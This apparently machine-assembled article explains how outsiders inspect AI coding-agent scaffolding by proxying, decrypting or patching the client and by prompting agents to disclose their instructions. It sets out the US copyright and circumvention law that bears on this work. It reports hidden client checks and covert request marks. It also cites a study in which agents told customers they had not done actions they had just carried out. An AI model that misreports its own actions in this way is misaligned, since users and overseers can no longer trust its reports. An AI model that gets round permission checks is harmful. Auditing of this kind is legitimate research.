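# Independent inspection of AI agent scaffolding: what the law and developers allow

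## What agent scaffolding is and how outsiders inspect it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands, searching the web or placing an order. The model only produces text. The software selects the text the model receives first, turns its replies into actions and often asks the user before running anything risky. Engineers call this software scaffolding, or a harness. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

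Many outsiders have reason to read an agent's scaffolding. A security researcher may want to know which commands the agent will run without asking permission, a bank what instructions its assistant received, and a rival how the product works. Reading it often takes little skill, because much of it is stored on the user's disk or sent over the user's network connection. Whether the law allows it is less clear and depends on which part someone reads and how they get it.

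### The parts of a coding agent

Coding agents are the easiest kind to inspect because several developers publish the source code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven agents, most of them built for coding, and finds the same seven subsystems around the model in nearly every one. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the small ones, needs about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool. Commercial products are much larger, but an outsider can start to understand one by looking at five parts.

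The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the program sends the prompt again every time. Developers mostly write these prompts by trial and error. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small research agent called Ark, whose prompt grew from 13 lines to 33 and became longer than the code that runs the agent. Commercial prompts are pages long. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a user's capture from December 2025, contains rules on tone (short answers, no emojis), planning (no time estimates) and which security work to refuse.

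Tool definitions describe the actions available to a model. Each has a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters. For example, the shell tool in OpenAI's coding agent Codex takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The descriptions also serve as instructions, which are sometimes consequential. In *claude-trace*, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes the description of a Claude Code tool for launching a helper agent, which includes the instruction that the helper's outputs "should generally be trusted".

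Scaffolding also includes injected reminders, which are text that the program, not the user, adds to the conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several, including the contents of the user's instruction files and a note that a file has changed on disk. It also says that if Claude follows a rule the user did not write, the rule may have come from a reminder.

The control loop keeps the agent running. Bolin (2026), an engineer on Codex, explains its version in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program sends the model a prompt. If the reply asks for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times. The loop stops when the model answers with an ordinary message. The prompt grows with each pass, so the program also has to manage memory, which it does by replacing the history with a summary when the conversation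 gets too long.

Permission checks determine which actions run immediately, which need the user's consent and which never run. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program asks before every file edit or shell command. Recent versions start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Such details can matter a good deal to a security researcher. For example, Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but third-party tools that the user connects run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

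If the user installs the agent, most of these parts run on the user's machine (client side), and the rest run on the developer's computers (server side).

| Part | Where it sits | What shows it to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and reminders from the installed program | Client side | The program's files; the requests it sends |
| Tool definitions | Mostly client side | The program's files; the requests it sends |
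| Control loop | Client side | The program's files; the order of its requests |
| Permission checks | Mostly client side | The program's files; requests to a classifier, where there is one |
| Memory and session history | Client side, with some encrypted items from the server | Files on the user's disk; the requests |
| The developer's further instructions and filters | Server side | Nothing on the user's machine |

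With many agents, users can inspect far less. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*), so users can access almost none of its scaffolding.

### Following one request

Interception means recording the messages between a program on one's own machine and the developer's servers. With Claude Code, the simplest method is to change the address to which the program sends its requests, which Anthropic provides a setting for. Companies use this setting to route their employees' traffic through their own gateway, and Anthropic lists audit logging as one use of such a gateway. *agent-interlude*, a free logging program, uses the same setting on a single machine.

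Suppose a user wants to see what happens when they ask Claude Code to fix a failing test. They start agent-interlude, which runs a proxy, a small relay program, on port 8788 of their own computer. They then start Claude Code with one environment variable, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, pointing at that port. When they type their request, Claude Code assembles a message with three main fields: the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, which is just the user's sentence plus any reminders. It sends this message to the proxy unencrypted, because the user supplied a plain local address. The proxy saves a copy without the login credentials to a log file and forwards the request to Anthropic over an ordinary encrypted connection.

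Anthropic's server runs the model and streams back a reply, in this case probably a call to the shell tool to run the tests. The proxy copies the reply and passes it to Claude Code, which checks that the command is permitted, runs it, and sends a second request containing everything in the first plus the test results. The proxy logs this request too. One typed sentence can produce dozens of log entries. agent-interlude compares them to separate the fixed text of the prompt from the parts that the program fills in each time, such as the date and the state of the user's code repository. Codex takes slightly more work because its standard configuration ignores the equivalent variable, so the user has to define a custom provider in a settings file.

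This method misses some traffic. According to Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*, at least two checks go straight to Anthropic whatever address the user has set, including a safety check on web domains that the agent tries to fetch. Claude Code also leaves out a few diagnostics and default settings when it is not connected to Anthropic directly. The log is therefore not an exact record of normal use.

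A second method catches the traffic that the first one misses, by decrypting it. Normally the program checks a server's certificate before sending it encrypted messages. The blog tutorial *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* sets up a proxy with its own certificate and configures a single Claude Code process to trust that certificate. The proxy decrypts each message, records it, encrypts it again and sends it on. Because the proxy handles connections to any host, the tutorial's transcript includes usage data sent to an outside monitoring company and web pages that the agent fetched directly. It also includes the user's readable login token, so anyone who shares such a file without removing the token gives away access to their account. According to the tutorial, only authorization separates debugging one's own network this way from attacking somebody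 else's, a point that comes up again in much of the legal argument.

Patching the program records its data without intercepting network traffic. Claude-trace, a tool by the programmer Mario Zechner, replaces the functions that Claude Code uses to send and receive data when the program starts. The new versions also save an unencrypted copy, so no proxy or certificate is necessary. The log looks much the same as the others. But the user is running an altered version of the developer's program, which a contract or statute may treat differently from changing a setting.

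### What stays on the server

All three methods record what the program sends, which differs slightly from what the model receives. In Bolin's account of Codex, the program supplies the tools and instructions, while OpenAI's server arranges them and alone controls the content of the system message. Codex ranks messages by role, with the system role first, so a user cannot log the highest-priority instructions. Claude Code puts a short block containing the version number and a fingerprint of the conversation at the start of the system prompt, and Anthropic's server removes it before the model processes the rest.

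Other material does pass through the user's machine, but it is encrypted. OpenAI encrypts the summary that replaces a long conversation and some of the model's reasoning before returning them, and the program sends both back without being able to read them. Filters on the server leave even less evidence, so if a request fails, the log may not show whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it.

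Outsiders can easily read too much into a gap in a log. In the spring of 2026 Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files from her own machine to show that the product had become worse. A member of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, thanked her for the analysis but disputed part of it, saying that a new setting hid the model's thinking from the interface but did not change the thinking itself. An outsider with only the client's files would have trouble checking that reply.

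When logging fails, people sometimes ask the agent for its instructions. This can reveal text that exists only on the server, but the answer may be incomplete or made up, and the user has no original to check it against.

### Why outsiders look

The best-known case of a prompt going wrong involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement quoted by the news site IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorized and said it had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever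 made the change got around xAI's review process. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for an episode in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and inviting comment on every change. It also promised tighter review and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. Users of X could see that something was wrong with the answers, but the prompt was on xAI's side, where no proxy on a user's machine would have caught it. The explanation rests on xAI's word. Publication helps with that, though only up to a point, because a reader of GitHub cannot confirm that the posted text is the text in use.

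Claude Code is a less dramatic example, but one where inspection could have done more. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints that the agent had got worse and found three causes, all in the scaffolding and its settings (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). In early March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Later that month it shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for more than an hour. In April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers, and a later test found that this line lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic's internal use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

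All three changes altered the requests that Claude Code sends: an effort setting, an instruction to clear old reasoning, and a sentence in the prompt. A user who had kept logs from February could have found all three by comparing them with later requests. Proving that these changes caused the decline took controlled tests, but the logs would have narrowed the search.

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolding generally matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of coding problems in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the standard one. But these examples are mostly published cases, and people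 are more likely to publish a large gap than a small one. Controlled comparisons show much smaller average effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in success and the model for only 2.7%, while the task mattered most. For safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models and attributed 0.5% of the variance to the scaffold, according to *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026).

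Averages can hide large differences between models, though. Huyut put four models into five scaffolds and ran each pairing through 156 cases at a simulated bank, counting a case as right if the agent broke no conduct rule and didn't refuse something it should have done. One model got 93.6% of cases right when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. Another model's scores for the five scaffolds were within two points of each other. The test for such differences between models fell a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so Huyut treats the pattern as suggestive. Other studies also suggest that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), no scaffold leads consistently, yet with one model a scaffold beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points over two runs. *V³AST-Bench* (2026),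 a safety benchmark for coding agents, finds that the choice of scaffold affects stronger models more than weaker ones.

If effects depend on the pairing, testing the bare model or averaging over many products reveals little about a particular product. Somebody has to examine the agent as people use it. Huyut's study also gives a reason to read the logs. In 26% of the violations, the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just carried out. Someone reading only the chat would have recorded a correct refusal, but the tool calls showed that the agent had acted.

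Developers publish too little to make such inspection unnecessary. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with the companies. They found that 23 of the agents were fully closed and the other seven had open-source scaffolding. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. Only four agents had a safety report covering the agent itself, as opposed to the model underneath. Claude Code was the best documented, with some public information of all eight kinds. Yet Anthropic had chosen not to publish its prompts, as Willison noted in June 2025, so outsiders who wanted to read them had to extract them.

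### Five acts, four bodies of law

Inspection comes down to five acts, which the law does not treat alike.

1. Reading the shipped program: unpacking the files that the developer delivered and reading the prompts, tool definitions and permission rules inside. With Codex this requires no unpacking, because OpenAI publishes the source. Claude Code is closed, and copies of its code have drawn copyright takedowns.
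2. Logging one's own traffic: recording what the program sends and receives, whether through a changed address or an added certificate.
3. Modifying the client: altering the program on disk or as it runs. Claude-trace does this in order to make a log, and a researcher might also switch off a check to see what the agent does without it.
4. Prompting the deployed system to disclose its instructions: asking or tricking the agent into revealing them. This act takes place on the developer's computers, and it is the only one of the five that can draw out instructions held there.
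5. Publishing the findings: anything from a description or a quoted line to the full text of a prompt.

One project may involve several of these activities. A person who runs claude-trace and posts the result has modified the client, logged traffic and published, and could face legal risk for one of these but not another.

Copyright law lets a program's author control who may copy it, and a developer may claim the same control over the text of a long prompt. Separately, the anti-circumvention rule in Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to circumvent an access control (a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work) or to distribute tools for doing so.

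Computer misuse law covers access to computers, regardless of what the intruder copies. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. It is therefore a greater concern for inspectors who access the developer's servers than for those who only read files on their own disks.

Users must agree to a product's terms of service, which are a contract, before using it. These terms may forbid reverse engineering or extracting prompts even where no statute does, and a user who breaks them risks losing the account or being sued.

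Trade secret law protects valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer may find it harder to show such steps if its program sends its prompt in readable form to any address the user picks than if the prompt stays on the developer's own servers. The medical AI company OpenEvidence, which keeps its prompt on its own servers, has sued over attempts to obtain it.

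## Claude Code: reading a shipped program and publishing what it contains

Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025. Like most closed-source programs, it ships in a form that is tedious to read. A tool called a bundler joins the source files, shortens the names of variables and functions, and removes the programmers' comments. Bundlers mostly leave longer text unchanged, because changing it would change what the program does. Anyone can therefore find most of the prompts and tool descriptions by searching the installed files, without reconstructing the code around them.

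Recovering the original source takes more work unless the developer also ships a source map, which is a debugging file that links the scrambled code to the files it came from.

### The takedowns of 2025

Within weeks of the launch, developers were posting source code on GitHub that they had extracted from the official package. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice against one of these copies, which a developer had posted under the username dnakov. Accounts of the episode often give the date as April 2025, when the press picked it up, but the notice that GitHub (2025) published is dated 10 March. GitHub disabled the copy along with all its forks, 438 repositories in total. (A fork is a user's own copy of a repository, which stays linked to the original.)

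GitHub took down 15 repositories in response to a second notice of the same date, which it also published (GitHub, 2025). The notice concerned OpenAGI, a coding assistant. Its developer had built it from the extracted code and removed the login requirement. Anthropic asked for removal in both cases, although OpenAGI competed directly with the product and a copy posted for reading does not.

On GitHub's form, Anthropic answered "No" both times when asked whether it uses technological measures to control access to the work. A researcher accused of breaking Section 1201 by unpacking that early version could cite the answer, though it would be weaker evidence about later versions.

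### The accidental release of March 2026

A year later, Anthropic itself published the source code by mistake. Version 2.1.88 of the package included a source map of about 60 megabytes, covering more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. The security company Trend Micro explains that Anthropic's build tool generates source maps by default and that nobody had configured the packaging software to exclude them. The article *Inside Claude Code* dates the package to 30 March, while PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the release to 31 March. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and posted the code on X.

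Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed the scaffolding but not the model's weights.

Anthropic withdrew the package and again asked GitHub to take down copies. GitHub acts against a whole network of forks if the network has more than 100 repositories and the copyright owner states that most of them infringe as much as the parent repository. Anthropic's lawyer made that statement, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. Some were forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository and contained nothing from the leak. One developer, Theo, had changed only a file of instructions for the agent in his fork. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote, "This was not intentional," and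 said the company was working with GitHub to fix it.

Anthropic narrowed its takedown request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, according to Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. The 8,100 in the title is the number of repositories GitHub had disabled, not the number of notices, so about 99% of those repositories fell outside the final request.

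The ideas in the code remained available despite the takedowns. Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program's core in another language, Python, and posted the result as Claw-Code, which was still online at the end of April.

Many captures of Claude Code's system prompt have also stayed online, including the user's capture from December 2025 and the passages Willison quoted in June 2025. Some reproduce far more of Anthropic's wording than a typical audit would need. But leaving copies alone does not license them, and Anthropic could still object.

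### What readers found

The most relevant discovery for auditors in the leaked source may be a check that the client is genuine. The blog post *Undercover mode, decoy tools and a 3167 line function* describes it as cryptographic verification of legitimate copies of the program. In such schemes, the official program typically attaches a value to its requests that other software cannot easily produce. The server checks this value and can refuse requests from an altered client or treat them differently. An auditor who patches Claude Code might therefore lose access, or might test something other than the normal service. The client code does not show which would happen, because the server decides how to respond when the check fails. It is also uncertain whether US law would treat this check as an access control, and the question came up again when researchers sought a copyright exemption for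 AI research.

The same post reports that Claude Code could add decoy tool definitions to its traffic to spoil the data of competitors who copy it to train their own models. Someone who logs that traffic might therefore list tools the agent does not have. Checking the list against the program's code or the tools the agent calls would reduce this risk.

Some findings concern users more directly. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the source for company names and found more than 120. The program formats output from some vendors' tools but shows raw data from others. It can also fetch certain companies' documentation without the user supplying an address. A user comparing two developer tools inside Claude Code would have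 no reason to suspect that the program treats them differently.

Leaked source can also mislead. Readers found an "undercover mode" that removes signs of AI involvement from code contributions, and Scientific American took the leak as evidence that AI tools conceal their role. But finisky explains in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* that the mode exists only in Anthropic's internal version, because the build process strips it from the public one. The source also contained dozens of features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not released. An auditor has to inspect the installed program to find out what users run.

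In June 2026, a developer called Thereallo inspected Claude Code "for privacy reasons" and published the findings in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026). The installed program, version 2.1.196, contained a function that altered the date line of the system prompt.

屠 (2026) reports in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* that the function ran only if the user had changed the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. Logging proxies such as agent-interlude depend on the same setting. If the computer was in a Chinese time zone, the function changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. It then compared the new address with a list of 147 entries, which 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, says included Chinese AI companies and services that resell access to Claude. Depending on the match, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with one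 of three characters that look almost identical. Anthropic's server could read the result from the prompt. The security company Malwarebytes pointed out that a person reading a log would see ordinary English unless they examined the character codes.

Anthropic had disguised the code so that a simple text search would miss it, and the April release notes did not mention it, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called the code an experiment to stop unauthorized reselling and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic removed it in early July. China's government then warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, according to Hale's (2026) *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The covert marks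 that Thereallo found don't fit that description, because they gave Anthropic information about a user's time zone and proxy but gave nobody access to the machine.

Users can find other faults without unpacking the program. In November 2026, several developers found in their own session histories that Claude Code had sent their email addresses to websites. One blamed this for dozens of fraudulent emails a day (Lazzaroni, 2026, *Claude Code*). Claessens (2026) reports in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs* that Anthropic acknowledged the problem and began releasing fixes. Tests published on 9 November raised doubts about the first fix.

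### How a copyright takedown works

The takedown procedure comes from Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, another part of the DMCA. It shields websites from damages for what their users post if they promptly remove infringing material when a copyright owner notifies them. No judge is involved unless somebody sues.

1. Notice. The owner identifies the original work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. Whoever signs also swears, under penalty of perjury, to have authority to act for the owner. Federal courts in California and other western states require the owner to consider fair use first, and both of Anthropic's 2025 notices state that it did.
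2. Removal. The website checks that the notice is complete and takes the material down. It does not have to decide whether the owner is right. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a user who gets the chance to fix the problem first has about one business day to do so.
3. Counter-notice. The user may swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. This means giving a name and address, and agreeing that a federal court may hear the case.
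4. Lawsuit or restoration. The website forwards the counter-notice to the owner. If the owner doesn't sue, the website puts the material back 10 to 14 business days after receiving it.

The owner can also retract or narrow the notice, which is how most of the repositories disabled in 2026 became eligible to return.

Both websites and their users have a financial incentive to accept takedown notices. According to a commentary on longform.social, a website that ignores a genuine notice risks damages of up to $150,000. The statute sets this maximum per work, for deliberate infringement. The user who posted the material faces the same risk if they file a counter-notice, and usually has less money. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns owners that they can owe damages for false claims. This applies only if they knew the claim was false, so an honest mistake of the kind Cherny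 described would probably not be penalised.

Because of forks, one notice can affect many repositories. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice. These numbers are available because GitHub posts the valid notices it receives, with personal details removed, which gives this part of the law a clearer public record than most others in the area.

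A takedown notice under Section 512 works well against republished code because the owner can point to two matching files. A description of the code usually copies nothing that copyright protects, since copyright covers an author's expression but not the underlying ideas, procedures and methods of operation. A report that Claude Code marks the date line when it detects a Chinese time zone, for example, explains how the program works without copying it. Section 512 covers only copyright, so it doesn't apply to a claim that the report reveals a trade secret or breaks a contract.

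Rewritten code falls somewhere in between. Ball (2026) writes in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that copyright protects code only as written, and that studying a program and writing something similar is generally lawful. That is broadly right, but courts can also find infringement where a programmer copies a program's detailed structure without its exact lines. Jenkins is more doubtful about Claw-Code, which may count as an adaptation of Anthropic's program. To avoid this risk, companies traditionally have some engineers study a program and others write the replacement. An AI system that reads the original and then rewrites it does both jobs. No court has ruled on Claw-Code.

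### Copying code in order to study it

An auditor normally has to copy a program to study it, for example by unpacking it into a new folder or loading it into an analysis tool. US law may allow this copying as fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In two decisions, the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied these factors to reverse engineering.

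In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges, converted the machine code into readable form, and compared the programs to learn what the console required. They wrote these requirements in a manual, and Accolade then wrote its own games. The court held that copying the code for study was fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the unprotected functional parts. The judges reasoned that a ban would in effect give Sega a monopoly over ideas that copyright leaves free.

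*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) went a little further. Connectix sold software that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To build it, engineers copied the PlayStation's built-in control software and repeatedly ran it to observe its behaviour. The finished product contained none of Sony's code. Sony argued that Connectix had made more copies than it needed, but the court ruled that fair use did not depend on choosing the method that required the fewest copies. It also accepted that Sony might lose some console sales to Connectix through legitimate competition.

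An auditor of Claude Code seems to have a good case under these rulings, and in some respects a better one than Accolade or Connectix had. The copyright statute lists criticism and research as examples of fair purposes. An audit report doesn't replace the product, and lost sales count against fair use only when the new work substitutes for the original, not when justified criticism drives customers away. The auditor copies the whole program, but so did the engineers in both cases, and the courts gave this little weight because the engineers used those copies only internally.

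The fit is imperfect, though, because both companies were building compatible products, and Jenkins reads the decisions as resting on that need. The *Sega* court referred more generally to a legitimate reason for access, which leaves room for auditing, but the case did not involve an audit. Anthropic could also argue that copying the program was unnecessary if a traffic log would answer the auditor's question. The auditor could point to the hidden date marks in reply, since a log alone would not show why a hyphen had become a slash.

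How an auditor obtained the copy also matters. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), another federal appeals court rejected fair use for code that Atari's lawyers had obtained from the Copyright Office under false pretences. It held that a person claiming fair use must have an authorized copy. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court expressed doubt about whether bad faith matters to fair use, but an auditor who unpacks an installed program still has a stronger legal position than one who downloads a leaked copy from a stranger. People who installed version 2.1.88 while it was available are an unusual case, because Anthropic itself delivered the source map to them.

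None of this excuses publishing the code afterwards. Connectix won partly because its engineers kept Sony's code on their own machines, whereas OpenAGI's developer distributed Anthropic's code as a working product. An auditor who prints the ten lines that alter the date, to prove they exist, has a strong fair use argument. Posting the whole program as an appendix would be much harder to justify. Fair use also does not override a ban on reverse engineering in the terms of service.

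### How far copyright protects a system prompt

Fair use matters only if copyright protects the quoted prompt. No US court appears to have decided how far copyright covers a system prompt, so the answer has to come from general principles.

Copyright protection requires only a small amount of creativity, and a prompt that runs to several pages, with its own explanations and examples, probably has enough. Computer programs qualify as literary works even though they exist to make a machine do something, and a prompt looks even more like ordinary writing.

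But much of a prompt may fall outside that protection. Copyright doesn't cover short phrases or methods of operation, and courts usually refuse to protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. "Do not use emojis" would be unprotected on any of these grounds. A defendant could also argue that wording found by trial and error reflects technical choices rather than creative ones. The most likely result is thin protection, which would cover copying the whole text or long passages of it, but not a single rule.

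Another difficulty is that US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the Supreme Court declined to review. Jenkins cites reports that Anthropic's staff wrote around 90% of Claude Code with Claude Code. If the model also drafted parts of the prompt, Anthropic might own only what people selected, arranged or rewrote. How much human work is enough remains unsettled, but Ball suggests that *Allen v. Perlmutter* may clarify this. That case concerns an image that a person made by giving an AI system hundreds of instructions.

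Takedown notices are unlikely to settle any of this. An owner can send one without registering the work or explaining who wrote it. Before the owner can sue over an American work, the Copyright Office must decide whether to register it, and the Office asks applicants to disclose any substantial AI-generated content. A developer unsure of its rights in a prompt therefore has reason to send a notice but not sue.

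The uncertainty matters less to an auditor who quotes only a short passage. Quoting the instruction that a helper agent's outputs "should generally be trusted", in order to criticize it, would be fair use on almost any view. Reproducing the full prompt is riskier, even to let others check the analysis. Courts have also been less willing to excuse copying from unpublished works. Anthropic distributes Claude Code's main prompt to everyone who installs the program, so it could struggle to argue that the text is unpublished. A developer whose prompt never leaves its servers would have a better argument for that.

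### Agents with openly licensed clients

Most of these copyright questions don't arise with some agents. OpenAI and Google released their command-line coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, under the Apache License 2.0. The licence allows anyone to copy, change and republish the code, including commercially, if they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. The permission is irrevocable, so auditors could keep using the versions already released even if either company changed the licence for later ones.

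An auditor can therefore publish the whole client-side prompt of either agent without relying on fair use. They can also share a modified version for other people to run, whereas sharing a modified Claude Code would invite a notice like the one against OpenAGI. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) shows how detailed an inspection this makes possible. It analysed the source of Codex, Gemini CLI and three other agents as of March 2026, and assigned every file to a component of the agent's architecture. It published the resulting map so that others could check it against the same code.

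The licences cover only the client, not Codex's system message, which stays on OpenAI's server, or the Gemini models and any filters around them, which run on Google's computers. Both companies can change those parts without publishing anything, and their terms of service still apply to an account that connects through a modified client.

Open code also reveals more about some safeguards than others. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex originally relied on the operating system to confine the agent, while Claude Code relied on several layers of review. An outsider can read the rules of such a sandbox and test them on their own machine. Codex has since added Guardian, a classifier similar to one of Claude Code's layers. The source shows when Codex calls Guardian and what it does with the result, but finding out which actions Guardian will approve takes repeated testing.

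## The United States copyright exemption for security research

Anthropic's takedown notices concerned what people did with Claude Code's source once they had it. Section 1201 applies earlier, when someone breaks a digital lock to reach a copyrighted work. An auditor who reads prompts stored on disk as plain text faces little risk under Section 1201. If developers encrypted those prompts, an auditor could break the law just by decrypting them, even without quoting or publishing them. Since 2015 an exemption has protected some researchers who break such locks, but its terms suit searches for security flaws much better than other kinds of audit.

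### The two bans in Section 1201

The first ban is on circumventing an access control. The statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office reproduces in *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, defines circumvention broadly to include decrypting a work, or bypassing, removing or deactivating a protective measure, without the copyright owner's authorization. A measure counts as an access control if people ordinarily need information or a process, such as a password or a decryption key, to access the work.

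The second ban covers tools. Nobody may make, import or distribute a product or service whose main purpose is circumvention, that has little other commercial use, or that its seller markets for circumvention. Meeting any one of these tests is enough. A parallel rule covers tools for defeating copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work after they have lawful access to it. The Office's slide deck *Section 1201 of Title 17* sets out how the bans fit together:

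| Type of lock | Does Section 1201 forbid breaking it? | Does it forbid distributing tools to break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Yes | Yes |
| Copy control | No, though the copying may infringe copyright | Yes |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2023) describes claims for circumventing access controls as "independent of any infringement of copyright". Fair use is a defence to infringement, so it may not help someone whom a developer sues only for circumvention.

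Courts disagree about whether circumvention must be linked to copyright infringement to be illegal. The Federal Circuit required a reasonable link in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the appeals court for California and other western states rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, so an auditor should probably plan for that court's stricter reading.

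A copyright owner can sue for its losses or for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. Criminal charges require a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so most academic audits would not qualify, but a consultant's paid audit might.

### Exceptions in the statute

Congress included some permanent exceptions when it passed the law in 1998. The one for reverse engineering lets a lawful user of a program break its lock to learn what another, independently created program needs to work with it. Accolade's engineers, who studied Sega's console to make compatible games, would have fit this exception. An auditor usually doesn't, because interoperability has to be the sole purpose of breaking the lock.

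The exception for encryption research covers people who look for flaws in the encryption that protects copyrighted works. They must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court considers, among other things, whether they have relevant training or work in the field, and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. Someone who only wants to read an encrypted prompt would struggle to qualify.

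The exception for security testing requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer, which seems easy to meet on one's own laptop. The exception does not apply if the testing breaks any other law. It also favours testers who use their findings solely for the computer owner's security or share them directly with the developer, so a researcher who plans to publish is at a disadvantage.

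Researchers found these exceptions too narrow to rely on. In *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017), the security company Rapid7 explained that independent researchers still risked civil and criminal liability unless the copyright holder had authorized them to break each lock. The Copyright Office recommended in a 2017 policy study that Congress widen the exceptions for security testing and encryption research, but Congress has not done so.

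Another exception lets users disable software that secretly collects personally identifying information about their online activities. It probably doesn't cover the marks that Thereallo found in Claude Code's date line, because a time zone and a proxy address hardly identify a person. Even if it did, it would allow users only to find and disable the function that collects the data, not to read the rest of the program.

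### How the three-yearly rulemaking works

Congress also created what it called a "fail-safe". Every three years, the Librarian of Congress must consider whether the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, and may exempt particular classes of works for the next three years.

Anyone can propose an exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2021), supporters must show that people want to use the works in ways that probably don't infringe copyright, and that the ban is harming those uses or probably will within three years. They must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. The Office also weighs how the ban affects research, criticism and teaching, and how circumvention affects the market for the works.

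The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes the current procedure. After receiving petitions, the Office groups the new proposals into classes and takes three rounds of written comments, first from supporters, then from opponents, and then from supporters in reply. It then holds hearings on whatever remains unclear. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, and makes a written recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision.

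Every exemption expires after three years, and supporters once had to prove their case from scratch each time. Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has offered a shorter route to renewal. A petitioner explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption and swears that nothing important has changed since it was granted. The Office then recommends renewal unless it receives "meaningful opposition", meaning evidence that the earlier record is no longer reliable, such as a new court ruling or a change in the market. Anyone who wants to widen an exemption still has to go through the full process.

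### The security research exemption from 2015 to 2021

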